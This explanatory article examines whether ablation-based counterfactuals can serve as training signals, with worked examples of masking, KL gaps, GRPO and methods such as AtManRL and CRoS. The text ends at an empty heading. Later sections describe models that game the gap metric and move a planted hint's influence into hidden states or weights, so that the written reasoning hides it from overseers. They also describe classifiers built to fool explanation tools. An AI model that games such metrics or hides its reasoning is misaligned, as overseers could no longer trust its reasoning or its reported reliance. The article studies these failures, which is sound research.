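# Are ablation-based counterfactuals reliable enough to serve as training signals?

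## What an ablation-based counterfactual is and how it becomes a training signal

An ablation-based counterfactual is an estimate of what a neural network would have output without some part of its input, written reasoning or internal activity. A researcher runs the network twice, once intact (the full run) and once with that part ablated (the masked run). Ablating a part means replacing it with something that carries no information about the case at hand, or hiding it from the rest of the network. The difference between the two outputs is the counterfactual gap, and a large gap suggests that the output depended on the ablated part.

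Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have long used ablations as a diagnostic. In 2025 and 2026, several groups trained models to widen or narrow the gap between their normal and ablated outputs. This is attractive because a model that answers questions about pictures can often answer from the wording of the question alone, and a model that writes out its reasoning can reach an answer that depends little on what it wrote. If removing the picture hardly changes the answer, a training method can penalise that. But an ablation also puts the network into a condition that it may never have met in training. Whether the gap is a suitable training signal depends largely on how much of it comes from that unfamiliar condition rather than from the missing information.

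### Tokens, hidden states and attention

Most of this work concerns transformers, the design that most language models now use. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Models that accept pictures do the same with small square patches of the image. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. The vector at one position after a given layer is the hidden state there, and any intermediate value the network computes is an activation.

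*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) describes each layer as adding two things to the hidden state at each position. An attention sublayer adds information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network adds something computed from that position alone. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it and repeats.

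Since attention is the only place where information crosses from one position to another, it is a natural place to cut. Learned matrices turn each hidden state into three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a position, the network multiplies that position's query with the key of every position it may read, which yields one score per position. A function called softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, so that they become positive weights adding up to one. The output is the average of the value vectors under those weights. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the whole operation as

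$$\text{Attn} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V,$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, and dividing by the square root of the key length $d_k$ keeps the scores from growing with the size of the vectors. $M$ is the attention mask. It is zero wherever one position may read another and minus infinity wherever it may not, because the exponential of minus infinity is zero and the blocked position then gets no weight. Every ordinary language model already has such a mask, which stops each position from reading the ones after it.

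*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses the stock prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". In a simplified example, one attention head, which is a single copy of the mechanism above, works at the final word "in" and reads only two positions. "Tower" has the value vector (4, 2) and "is" has (0, 2). Scores of 1.1 and 0 become weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the head outputs (3, 2). We also assume that the first number in the landmark's vector encodes the country, 4 for France and −2 for Italy, and that the second is 2 for every landmark, a constant background to which later layers have adapted.

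### Ways of taking a part away

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, write an intervention of this kind in the notation of causal inference. If $n$ is a component of the model $\mathcal{M}$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is some score of the output, the effect of forcing $n$ to take the value $a$ on input $x$ is

$$I = \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x \mid \text{do}(n \leftarrow a))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x)\big).$$

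The result depends on the choice of $a$. The table shows what happens to the example under each common choice, for a dataset of landmark prompts that is half French and half Italian.

| Method | Vector at "Tower" | Output of the head at "in" |
|---|---|---|
| Full run | (4, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Zero ablation | (0, 0) | (0, 0.5) |
| Mean ablation | (1, 2) | (0.75, 2) |
| Resample ablation, drawing "The Colosseum is in" | (−2, 2) | (−1.5, 2) |
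| Gaussian noise, drawing (−5, 7) | (−1, 9) | (−0.75, 7.25) |
| Input masking | whatever the network computes for a mask symbol | not fixed in advance |
| Attention masking | (4, 2), but unread | (0, 2) |

Zero ablation removes the country and also the constant 2, which carried no information about this landmark but was always present in the later layers' input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), a study of how such choices alter interpretability results, repeats an older observation that the zero point is arbitrary, so a vector of zeros need not mean "no information" to the rest of the network.

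Mean ablation replaces the vector with its average over a dataset. This removes what varies across the dataset and keeps what is constant, so the 2 stays. What counts as information depends on the dataset. With only French landmarks, the mean would be (4, 2) and the ablation would remove nothing. The mean in the example has a first number of 1, which no landmark there produces. Kramár and colleagues leave zero and mean ablation out of their formal setting because both can insert values that no real input produces.

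Resample ablation replaces the vector with one from a run on another input. The network really does produce these values, but they carry information about the wrong landmark, so the later layers receive positive evidence for Italy. One draw provides little information, so researchers average over many. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for damage, points out that mean ablation averages the activations and runs the network once, whereas resampling averages the effects. If a later layer computes the absolute value of the first number, the result is 1 under mean ablation, while under resampling it is 4 half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 3.

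Gaussian noise adds random numbers to the vector instead of replacing it. Researchers usually add it to the token embeddings, the vectors that the first layer receives, and Zhang and Nanda use noise with three times the embeddings' standard deviation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) classes this as a partial ablation because the noisy vector still depends on the input. A total ablation requires a replacement that is statistically independent of the input, such as zeros, means or resampled values. The leftover information matters because, according to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), the model can still recover the right completion when the noise is slightly weaker than usual.

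Input masking acts earlier, before the network computes anything. The researcher replaces words with a mask symbol or blanks out patches of a picture, and the network computes every later activation, including the attention weights, from the altered input. The example can't include a row of numbers for this method because the result depends on how the network processes a blank. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) notes that, in general, a sequence model trained only on complete sequences has had no training on mask tokens, so its output isn't guaranteed to match the correct average over what the hidden part might have been. The paper suggests random masking during training, which should make the masked predictions better calibrated.

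Attention masking, which Geva and colleagues call attention knockout, leaves every vector in place but stops one position from attending to another by setting the relevant entry of $M$ to minus infinity. The result differs from zeroing the value vector because softmax redistributes the blocked position's weight among the remaining positions, so "is" now supplies the entire output. In a real model, "is" comes after "Tower" and may already hold information about it from an earlier layer, so blocking the path does not guarantee that the information is absent.

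An input or internal state unlike those of ordinary operation is off-distribution. Each of these methods risks producing one, to different degrees.

### The gap in numbers

To turn two outputs into one number, researchers most often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a full run with probabilities $p_i$ and a masked run with probabilities $q_i$,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

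It is zero when the distributions are equal and has no upper limit, because some $q_i$ can be arbitrarily close to zero. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

Suppose a model classifies the traffic light in a photograph as red or green, and the full run gives probabilities of (0.9, 0.1). Over many such photographs, the model's answers average 60% red, so a masked run that has lost only the picture should give (0.6, 0.4). The gap between the two runs is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23 nats. Now suppose the blanked image also disrupts the computation, so that neither word gets coherent support and the masked run gives (0.5, 0.5). The gap rises to about 0.37 nats. The photograph contributed equally to the full run in both cases, but the disruption in the masked run makes the model's measured reliance on it higher.

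Li and Janson call the two ingredients deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that the removed part supplied. Spoofing is the effect of the replacement value itself, which can make the network treat the input as a different one or clash with the retained parts until later activations become incoherent. Any part of a gap that comes from the act of ablation, and not from the loss of information, is an artifact. We can't tell how much of the 0.37 is artifact from the masked output of (0.5, 0.5) alone, even though that output looks like ordinary uncertainty.

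A single case overstates the matter somewhat, and a little algebra shows by how much. Average the gap over all the photographs, write $\bar p$ for the average of the full runs, and assume that the masked output $q$ retains nothing of the picture. Then

$$\text{average gap} = I + D_{\text{KL}}(\bar p \parallel q),$$

where $I$ is the information that the picture gives about the model's answer. Let five photographs in eight yield (0.9, 0.1) and the other three yield (0.1, 0.9), which makes $\bar p$ equal to (0.6, 0.4). A sound masked run then has an average gap of 0.35 nats and the coin-flip run 0.37, so this mild breakage costs only 0.02. A masked run that breaks into confidence, at (0.01, 0.99), has an average gap of 2.44. The information term can never exceed the uncertainty in $\bar p$ itself, here 0.67 nats, while the error term has no ceiling. That matters little to someone reading off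 a measurement with a decent ablation. It matters a good deal to someone who intends to maximise the total.

### From a gap to an objective

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers in its matrices. Gradient training uses a loss, a number that is lower when the model does better. It computes how the loss would change with each weight, then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. When there is no example answer to copy, reinforcement learning has the model produce its own attempts and makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The reward can come from a program that checks the final answer.

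Much of the work on ablation-based training builds on one such algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and the checker rewards each with 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation, so if one of four answers is right, it scores about 1.73 and the others score about −0.58 each. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in answers that scored above average and lowers it for the rest, with a limit on the size of each step. As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains, GRPO does this without the second large network that older methods need to supply a baseline.

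A reward for right answers is indifferent to how the model reached them. The obvious repair is to add the counterfactual gap to the objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \lambda \, D(\text{full run}, \text{masked run}).$$

The positive number $\lambda$ sets how much the gap counts, and the minus sign means that lowering the total loss pushes the gap up. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses almost exactly this loss. Its task part is GRPO, and its gap is the KL divergence between runs on the original picture and on a copy with, for example, 60% of its patches masked. *RLP* (2025) applies a related idea to reasoning text, rewarding a stretch of reasoning by how much it raises the log-probability of the next word compared with a run without that reasoning.

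The weights being updated usually compute both runs, or stay close to the weights that do. An update can therefore widen the gap by making the full run rely more on the picture, which is the intended effect, or by making the masked run worse. $D$ has no term that distinguishes between the two.

The sign can also be reversed. Sometimes a part of the input is off limits, and the designer wants the answer to stay the same when it goes:

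$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, D(\text{full run}, \text{masked run}).$$

This is mainly applied to the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. People who supervise the model by reading this text need it to be faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) divides a transcript into prompt $P$, chain of thought $C$ and answer $A$, and uses attention masks to obtain the answer distribution with either $P$ or $C$ hidden. Hiding the reasoning should change the answer a lot, so $D_{\text{KL}}(p(A \mid P,C) \parallel p(A \mid P))$ should be high. Hiding the prompt but not the reasoning should change it little, so $D_{\text{KL}}(p(A \mid P,C) \parallel p(A \mid C))$ should be close to zero; otherwise, something in the prompt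 reached the answer without passing through the text. *CASE* (2026), a training method in this family, changes the instruction while holding the reasoning fixed, and trains the model to give the same answer.

Artifacts cause a different kind of harm when the sign is reversed. A masked run that breaks now produces a penalty, even if the model never used the forbidden part. Training then makes the model behave more sensibly under the mask, which may waste effort but is at least an improvement. Jia and colleagues note that a model whose answers carry no information passes the reversed test trivially, so the task loss has to rule out that solution.

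### Measuring a model and optimising against the measure

Ablating a finished model is an experiment that leaves its weights unchanged. Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the final position to the subject of a factual prompt, in a band of middle and upper layers of two language models, and the probability of the correct completion fell by up to 60%. If some of that drop was an artifact of the ablation, the estimate was too high. A second kind of ablation can check the first, and a bias that affects all components about equally still leaves their ranking usable.

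This does not guarantee that the measurement is good. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a planted hint had changed the answer. One model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 89.4% of the time and the other 54.3%, yet hiding the reasoning produced a smaller gap for the model that acknowledged the hint more often. A sound measure of dependence on the reasoning should give the opposite result. The researchers used gradient-based measures instead, and their training interventions did not change the reward.

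Once the gap is part of the objective, training searches for weights that score well, whether the score reflects the property the gap was meant to measure or an error in the measure. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) first took models trained only on correctness and cut their chains of thought short at successive points to measure how much the answer depended on them. They then added the same score to the reward. They also trained on a companion score for whether an outside model can reach the answer from the reasoning text alone. They worried that models trained on this second score would simply copy the question into their reasoning, so they checked the results with a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, a precaution that is unnecessary for models never trained on the score.

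Researchers can draw different conclusions from this. One view is that the gap is a rough but usable incentive, because the task reward keeps the full run accurate and repeated training with masks makes masked inputs familiar to the model. A more sceptical view is that training will widen the gap in the easiest way, often by making the masked run worse, and so reward artifacts without changing reliance. A third view is that researchers should abandon ablation as a training signal and score reliance on natural inputs, by substituting a different real photograph or hint and checking whether the answer changes as the new content requires.

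## The case for training on masked counterfactuals

Without anyone labelling the reasoning, a masked run can distinguish a model that works out its answer in its written reasoning from one that already has the answer and writes plausible reasoning to go with it. Someone training the model can also train it to cope with the masked state, which would address the obvious objection that this state is unfamiliar to the network. A researcher studying a finished model can't do this, and the case for training on masked counterfactuals depends mostly on that difference.

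### Cause, and who could label it

Suppose two models answer the same arithmetic questions. Each writes a few lines of working, and over thousands of questions the last line always matches the answer. The first model takes its answer from the working. In the second, the early layers compute the answer directly from the question, and the working follows from the same computation. We can't distinguish the models from transcripts, however many we collect, because the question is a common cause of the working and the answer, which is enough to make them agree. Hiding the working while leaving the question in place can reveal the difference. For example, the probability of the original answer might fall from 0.95 to 0.2 in the first model and stay at 0.95 in the second.

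The test will also show little change for a model that normally uses its working but could answer from the question alone. This is a false negative if the test is used for measurement, but it matters less for training, because a designer who wants the answer to depend on the working has reason to change that model too.

Human labels are a poor substitute for masked counterfactuals because people can judge whether a reasoning step is correct, but not whether the model used it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if we knew what mattered to a model, we would not need to estimate it. A second model acting as judge has the same difficulty. In *AtManRL*, Höth, Kersting and colleagues (2026) contrast their method with process reward models, which use outside supervision to score each reasoning step. Such scores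 track what an evaluator finds plausible, and plausible steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. The counterfactual gap can be measured with only the model itself, for any input that a program can mask.

This saves labels only on the reliance term, and the task reward still needs an answer key. It doesn't always save computation either. One extra masked run per answer takes little computation, but AtManRL fits a separate mask to every attempt, in 200 steps each. With eight attempts at each of eight questions, a batch takes 12,800 mask-fitting steps before the model's own weights are updated.

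### Making the masked state familiar

Networks can learn to work with parts missing. Dropout, a long-established technique, trains them to do this by setting a random fraction of activations to zero at each step. *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (2019) extends this to whole layers. After training with random layers missing, the network still performed strongly when layers were removed to reach various depths. Most large language models are now pretrained without dropout. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes this trend and found that dropout made models worse when they saw the data only once. Models pretrained this way can therefore only learn to handle masks in later training.

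Hooker and colleagues report the most striking numbers on how much this could matter. They tested methods that rank the pixels of a picture by importance. The usual test deletes the top-ranked pixels and measures how far the classifier's accuracy falls, but part of that fall may be an artifact of the deletion itself. Their remedy, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), also deletes the top-ranked pixels from the training pictures and trains a new network on the altered pictures.

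As a control, they replaced 90% of the pixels at random with the average colour. A standard image classifier that scored 76.68% on clean pictures fell to 0.5% on the damaged ones. A network of the same design, trained on pictures with the same damage, scored 63.53%, so about 63 of the 76 points that the first network lost were recoverable from the remaining pixels. Using the first network's drop to measure the information in the missing pixels would therefore overstate it by a factor of nearly six.

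Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give a different account of what goes wrong. They argue that, for one particular trained model, replacing the features is clearly what lowered its confidence. They trace the problem to what determines the model's response to the replacement. They imagine a language model fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of single words. A researcher scores a word's importance by replacing it with a mask symbol and comparing the model's outputs on the two. Because the symbol never appeared in the fine-tuning data, the model's output on it depends largely on the random starting weights and on settings such as regularisation strength, so these affect every importance score.

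Their remedy, Counterfactual Training, adds a copy of each training text with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words, chosen at random. This lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets and improved robustness to ablation by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly eliminated the differences between ways of removing a word, which had been as large as ten points in models trained without these copies.

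The treated models then did worse on measures of explanation quality. Comprehensiveness, one such measure, is the fall in the model's confidence when the selected words are removed, so it is in effect a counterfactual gap. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, random search found words whose removal lowered confidence by 55.8 points in ordinary models and 31.6 in treated models. Hase and colleagues attribute such differences to the unfamiliar inputs, which make it easier to find deletions that send confidence to an extreme. Some of the reduction may also come from the treated model spreading its dependence over more words. Either way, a training method that maximised comprehensiveness in the ordinary model could have gained a good deal from the unfamiliar inputs.

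### Exposure needs a target

Training needs a correct target for the masked output as well as masked inputs. In the traffic-light example, a masked run that has lost only the picture should give red a probability of 60%. Counterfactual Training trains the model on blanked photographs with their true labels, 60% of which are red. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is lowest when predicted probabilities equal the label frequencies, so training pulls the masked output $q$ towards (0.6, 0.4).

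We can add this masked-training loss, with weight $\alpha$, to an objective that also widens the gap with weight $\lambda$. Hold the full runs fixed and assume that their average $\bar p$ matches the label frequencies. The masked-training loss averages a constant plus $D_{\text{KL}}(\bar p \parallel q)$. The gap, as before, averages $I + D_{\text{KL}}(\bar p \parallel q)$, and it enters with a minus sign. The part of the total that depends on the masked run is then

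$$(\alpha - \lambda)\, D_{\text{KL}}(\bar p \parallel q).$$

If $\alpha$ is larger than $\lambda$, the best masked run is the sound one. The error term vanishes and the average gap equals $I$, the information that the picture gives about the answer, which is bounded. If $\alpha$ is smaller, including when there is no masked-training loss, the objective keeps improving as the masked run gets worse. The familiarity argument therefore holds if $\alpha$ is larger than $\lambda$, which a designer can arrange, but a loss that only widens the gap doesn't meet this condition. Jia and colleagues train the masked run in another way, with an update mask that hides the prompt from the answer tokens while the task loss adjusts the weights.

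There is good evidence that masked training works for classifiers. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model that fills in blanks, with half of each batch intact and the other half masked at rates drawn uniformly from 0% to 100%. Accuracy on unmasked text didn't fall on their 16 datasets. With every word masked, a model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. The mask-trained models reached this baseline, while normally fine-tuned models fell below it. A statistical test on internal activations also found masked texts consistently in line with the training distribution only after masked training, though the test can't prove that they belong to it. RoBERTa had also seen mask symbols in pretraining. Madsen and colleagues expect it to be harder to extend the method to models that write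 text from left to right, including those that produce chains of thought, and leave this to later work.

The fault may even be shallow enough to correct without retraining. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a brain-scan classifier that switches from "tumor" to "healthy" when black squares cover irrelevant parts of the scan, even though the tumor is still visible. They measure this bias as the KL divergence between the classes a model picks on ablated inputs and those it picks on clean ones, which is close to the error term above with its arguments reversed. A linear correction to the frozen model's output scores often did as well as retraining. For $m$ possible outputs, the full correction has $m^2 + m$ parameters, which is six for a two-way diagnosis and about ten billion for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A diagonal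 version has far fewer, but either version would need refitting as training changed the model.

### What familiarity leaves open

Training a model on masked inputs makes it familiar with masks, so its masked output becomes a better estimate of what the remaining input supports. This doesn't establish that the model used the hidden part when it ran on the full input, and the training itself can change whether it does.

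Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is different from the original. Their toy example shows how much this can matter. They generated data with 16 features that shared a common noise term. Only 4 of the features carried information about the label, and they removed the other 12 first. A linear model quickly lost accuracy without retraining but lost none when retrained, which they take as a success for ROAR. But a linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the other 4, so the original model did depend on features that the retrained model didn't need.

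This is less awkward for a trainer than for an analyst, since the trainer measures the same model that the training produces. It still has a drawback. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* hypothesizes that dropout leads models to store several independent copies of a fact. If training with masks has a similar effect, the model could learn to do without the part that the designer wanted it to use. A picture-masking method would then partly work against its own goal, because the loss that makes blanked pictures familiar also improves the model's guesses from the question alone.

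Masks can also carry information. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that must predict whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. If the mask always covers the object, a retrained network can infer the answer from the position of the blank area, so masking the object appears to have removed no information. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that training itself can create this problem. When one network selects the mask and another learns alongside it to predict from what is left, the choice of mask can come to encode the prediction. Random masks avoid this problem because they don't depend on the answer.

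Even random masks require a design choice that affects the score. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half the area of bird photographs and retrained on the result. Accuracy was 71% when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a single rectangle. Neither mask contained any information about the classifier. Neighbouring pixels largely repeat one another, so removing scattered pixels loses less information than removing a rectangle. A gap in accuracy measured with blocks therefore isn't on the same scale as one measured with scattered pixels.

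### AtManRL as a worked method

AtManRL applies the causal argument to written reasoning. It adds a penalty to the attention scores of the reasoning tokens before softmax and leaves the prompt and the answer alone. The reasoning stays in the context and is only partly blocked. Every entry of the mask starts at −0.4, and the implementation multiplies the entries by 10. The effective starting penalty is therefore −4, which cuts a token's attention weight before normalisation to about 2% of its original value.

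Gradient descent then adjusts the mask for 200 steps, with the model's weights frozen, to restore the probability of the answer. A clamp at zero stops the penalties from turning into boosts. Entries for tokens that matter should rise towards zero, while entries for filler should stay near −0.4. Höth and colleagues use "saliency" to mean the measurable effect of reasoning tokens on the answer, and they calculate a saliency reward by dividing the entries by −0.4 and averaging them. They add this to an outcome reward of 0 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, then update the model using GRPO without the division by the standard deviation.

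The printed formula appears to have the wrong sign. An entry still at −0.4 becomes 1 after the division, and a fully restored entry becomes 0. The reward is therefore highest when optimisation has restored nothing, which would happen if the answer didn't need the reasoning. Höth and colleagues say the quantity measures how strongly the reasoning tokens "must be re-enabled", which would be one minus the printed average.

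The formula as printed favours padding, whereas the description favours cutting it. Suppose a model writes 100 reasoning tokens, of which 10 matter and return to zero while the other 90 are filler and stay suppressed. The printed reward is 0.9 and the described one is 0.1. Deleting 50 of the filler tokens lowers the printed reward to 0.8 and raises the described one to 0.2.

In the experiments, training shortened the model's reasoning. Höth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and compared it with the same model trained on the outcome reward alone. They tested both on 1,000 problems from each of two benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, average reasoning length fell from 186.6 to 104.4 tokens. Stop words such as "the" fell from 28.8% to 21.6% of the text, while numbers rose from 11.4% to 16.8%. Pass@4, the share of problems with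 at least one right answer in four attempts, went from 90.0% to 89.6%. On MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from many subjects, length fell from 240.0 to 129.5 tokens and pass@4 went from 78.5% to 78.6%. The shorter reasoning suggests that the code used the intended sign and the printed formula is a slip. It doesn't prove this, because a short text that has no effect on the answer would also score well under the printed formula.

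The accuracy figures are a little less reassuring than they look. MMLU questions have four options, so four independent guesses would include the right one 68% of the time, and pass@4 has limited room to fall even if training harms the model. Shorter reasoning also doesn't show that the answer relies on the reasoning more. In the example above, deleting filler doubled the described reward without changing the answer's dependence on the 10 tokens that mattered. Höth and colleagues call saliency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and leave testing faithfulness to future work. They also suspect that the reward discourages self-correction, because a phrase like "Wait, let me rethink" may have little direct effect on the final answer.

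The familiarity argument also gives little support to AtManRL. Its policy update passes only through ordinary runs, and the suppressed runs supply only a number, so the model is never trained in the suppressed state. Höth and colleagues argue instead that the mask is gentle, and correctly note that it changes neither the input nor the positions of its tokens. But a penalty on every reasoning token at once may still produce attention patterns that never occur in ordinary use.

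Shorter reasoning should not be taken as a sign of success. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, with several counterfactual rewards. Two of these cut the reasoning short and rewarded the resulting change in the answer. Average reasoning length fell to 350 and 316 tokens, against 1,890 with a correctness reward alone. When a planted hint changed the answer, these models acknowledged it 4.8% and 10.7% of the time, against 18.8% for the model trained on correctness. The reward proposed in *CRoS* shuffles the reasoning steps instead, keeping all their content. It left the length at 1,762 tokens and raised acknowledgement to 34.0%, from 20.2% in the untrained model. A frozen copy of the starting model scores the original and shuffled versions, so training can't raise the reward by making the scorer worse at handling shuffled text. However,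 the scorer is also never trained on such text.

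## The case that such training rewards artifacts

Most of these methods use the model under training for both the full and masked runs, but its task reward depends only on the full run. Sceptics argue that training can therefore easily widen the gap between the two runs, and so earn the reward for it, by changing what the model does when something is missing without changing how it handles complete inputs.

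### What the task data leave undetermined

Let $f_\theta(P, C)$ be the distribution over answers that a model with weights $\theta$ gives for prompt $P$ and chain of thought $C$, and write $f_\theta(P, \varnothing)$ for the masked run, with the reasoning hidden. The task loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(P, C), A^*)\big],$$

the average over training examples of a loss $\ell$ that compares the output with the right answer $A^*$. The masked run doesn't appear in it. We can therefore take any model $f$ and define a second model $f'$ that agrees with $f$ whenever there is reasoning to read, and outputs some other distribution $q(P)$ when there is none. Both have the same task loss and the same accuracy on any ordinary test. But the gap for $f'$ is $D_{\text{KL}}(f(P,C) \parallel q(P))$, which we can make as large as we like by choosing $q$. A large gap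 is thus compatible with any full run, including one that ignores the reasoning.

This argument rests on underdetermination, since the task data fit many models that differ only in the masked run. The construction treats $f$ as a table whose entries we can edit one at a time, and a neural network is not such a table. But a similar result holds for smooth functions. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that for any classifier, there is another classifier with identical outputs on all the data and almost any gradient explanation we choose. A gradient explanation scores each input feature by how fast the output changes when that feature changes slightly. This is possible because real data vary in far fewer directions than the input space contains, and training settles the classifier's behaviour only along the directions in which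 the data vary.

Their theorem covers gradient-type explanations and not masking, but their bank example extends easily to an ablation. The bank scores loan applicants as 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, and a logistic function turns the score into a probability of approval. Everyone pays 40% tax, and the bank adds taxes paid as a third input. The quantity 0.4 × income − taxes is then zero for every real applicant, so the bank can add a thousand times it to the score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9, 400.1 and −1,000, and gender now looks trivial.

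Suppose we ablate the tax entry by setting it to zero. The original classifier gave taxes no weight, so its output stays the same. In the altered classifier, the score of a woman with an income of 1 rises from −0.8 (a 31% chance of approval) to 399.2 (practically certain approval). The two predictions differ by about 275 nats. An objective that rewarded reliance on taxes would strongly favour the altered classifier, although the two classifiers agree about every person who could apply.

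LIME and SHAP explain a prediction by altering input features and recording how the output changes. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues deliberately built a classifier that exploits this. It used only race to predict whether a criminal defendant would reoffend, but switched to an irrelevant feature whenever a second classifier detected that the input had been altered. The explanations then no longer identified race as important. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) extended the attack to a method designed to stay closer to real data. The attack worked because the method's scores could still depend on the model's behaviour at rare inputs.

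These results show that the loophole exists, but in the case of Slack and colleagues an adversary exploited it deliberately. A small example makes it easier to judge whether a model would learn to exploit it in ordinary training, without an adversary.

### Presence without content

Take a question with four options, of which A is right. A toy model works out the answer directly from the prompt and gives the options scores of (4.57, 0, 0, 0). One of its attention heads also detects whether there are any reasoning tokens to read, and outputs 1 if there are and 0 if not. The model multiplies its four scores by this number before softmax. With reasoning in view, A gets a probability of 0.97 and the other options 0.01 each. When a mask hides the reasoning, all four scores become zero and each option gets 0.25. The gap is

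$$0.97 \ln\frac{0.97}{0.25} + 3 \times 0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.25} \approx 1.22 \text{ nats}.$$

A second model takes its answer from the last line of the reasoning and can only guess without it. It produces the same two distributions, so it receives the same 1.22 nats. We can distinguish the models by inserting reasoning that was written for another question and names B in its last line.

| Reasoning in view | Model that reads the content | Toy model |
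|---|---|---|
| Its own, naming A | A, 0.97 | A, 0.97 |
| None | 0.25 each | 0.25 each |
| Another question's, naming B | B, 0.97 | A, 0.97 |
| Gap when hidden | 1.22 nats | 1.22 nats |
| Gap when swapped | 4.39 nats | 0 |

A model relies on its reasoning if changing the content of that reasoning would change the answer accordingly. The toy model does not rely on its reasoning in this sense, because the reward has trained it to depend on whether reasoning is present, regardless of its content.

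Capping the reward would not solve the problem. With four options, the information term from the earlier decomposition can't exceed ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, so a designer could set the cap there. This would remove the incentive for masked runs that are confidently wrong, but the toy model's reward stays below the cap.

The model's behaviour on masked inputs also has precedent. *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (2021) describes earlier work that trained text classifiers to give uniform outputs on artificial inputs far from the data, to curb overconfidence. An even guess is the desired response to a strange input in that setting, but under ablation-based training it earns the model credit for reasoning it never used.

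The toy model's gap also equals ln 4 minus the entropy of the full run, where entropy measures how uncertain the answer is. Training can therefore widen the gap just by making the full run more confident. Jia and colleagues found a related problem in a model trained to repair code. The gap from hiding the prompt depended strongly on the full run's entropy, but did not consistently rise or fall as the entropy increased.

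### The mirror case

When the sign is reversed, the designer penalises any change under removal, and the easiest solution is to make the masked run copy the full run by another route. In the bank example, suppose the classifier isn't allowed to use income, and the designer penalises it if hiding income changes its output. Training can replace the weight of 0.1 on income with a weight of 0.25 on taxes. Since taxes are 40% of income, every applicant's score stays the same. Hiding income now changes nothing, so the penalty is zero, but the decision still depends on income as much as before.

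In a language model, the other route can run through the hidden states. Suppose a prompt contains a planted hint that the answer is B. The designer stops the answer tokens from attending to the prompt, hoping that the hint can then affect the answer only through the written reasoning. The model writes "Let me consider each option carefully". Its hidden state at "carefully", computed while attending to the hint, encodes B. Both runs then give B a probability of 0.97, so the penalty is zero, even though a reader would find no trace of the hint in the reasoning. *CASE* acknowledges this limit of attention masking. Deleting the instruction before the model answers would block this route, but in the paper's comparison, masking gave better accuracy and faithfulness than deletion.

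Training can also move the influence of reasoning into the model's weights. *Masked Self-Distillation* (2026) does this deliberately, using two copies of one model. The teacher reads the question with the full reasoning, and the student reads it with some or all of the reasoning missing. Training minimises the KL divergence between their next-token distributions on text that the student writes. In the extreme case, the student reads only the question and has to absorb the whole reasoning process into its parameters. A designer who penalised the same divergence to remove the influence of some reasoning could get the same result. The reasoning would still influence the model's output but would no longer be visible.

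### How gradient descent could get there

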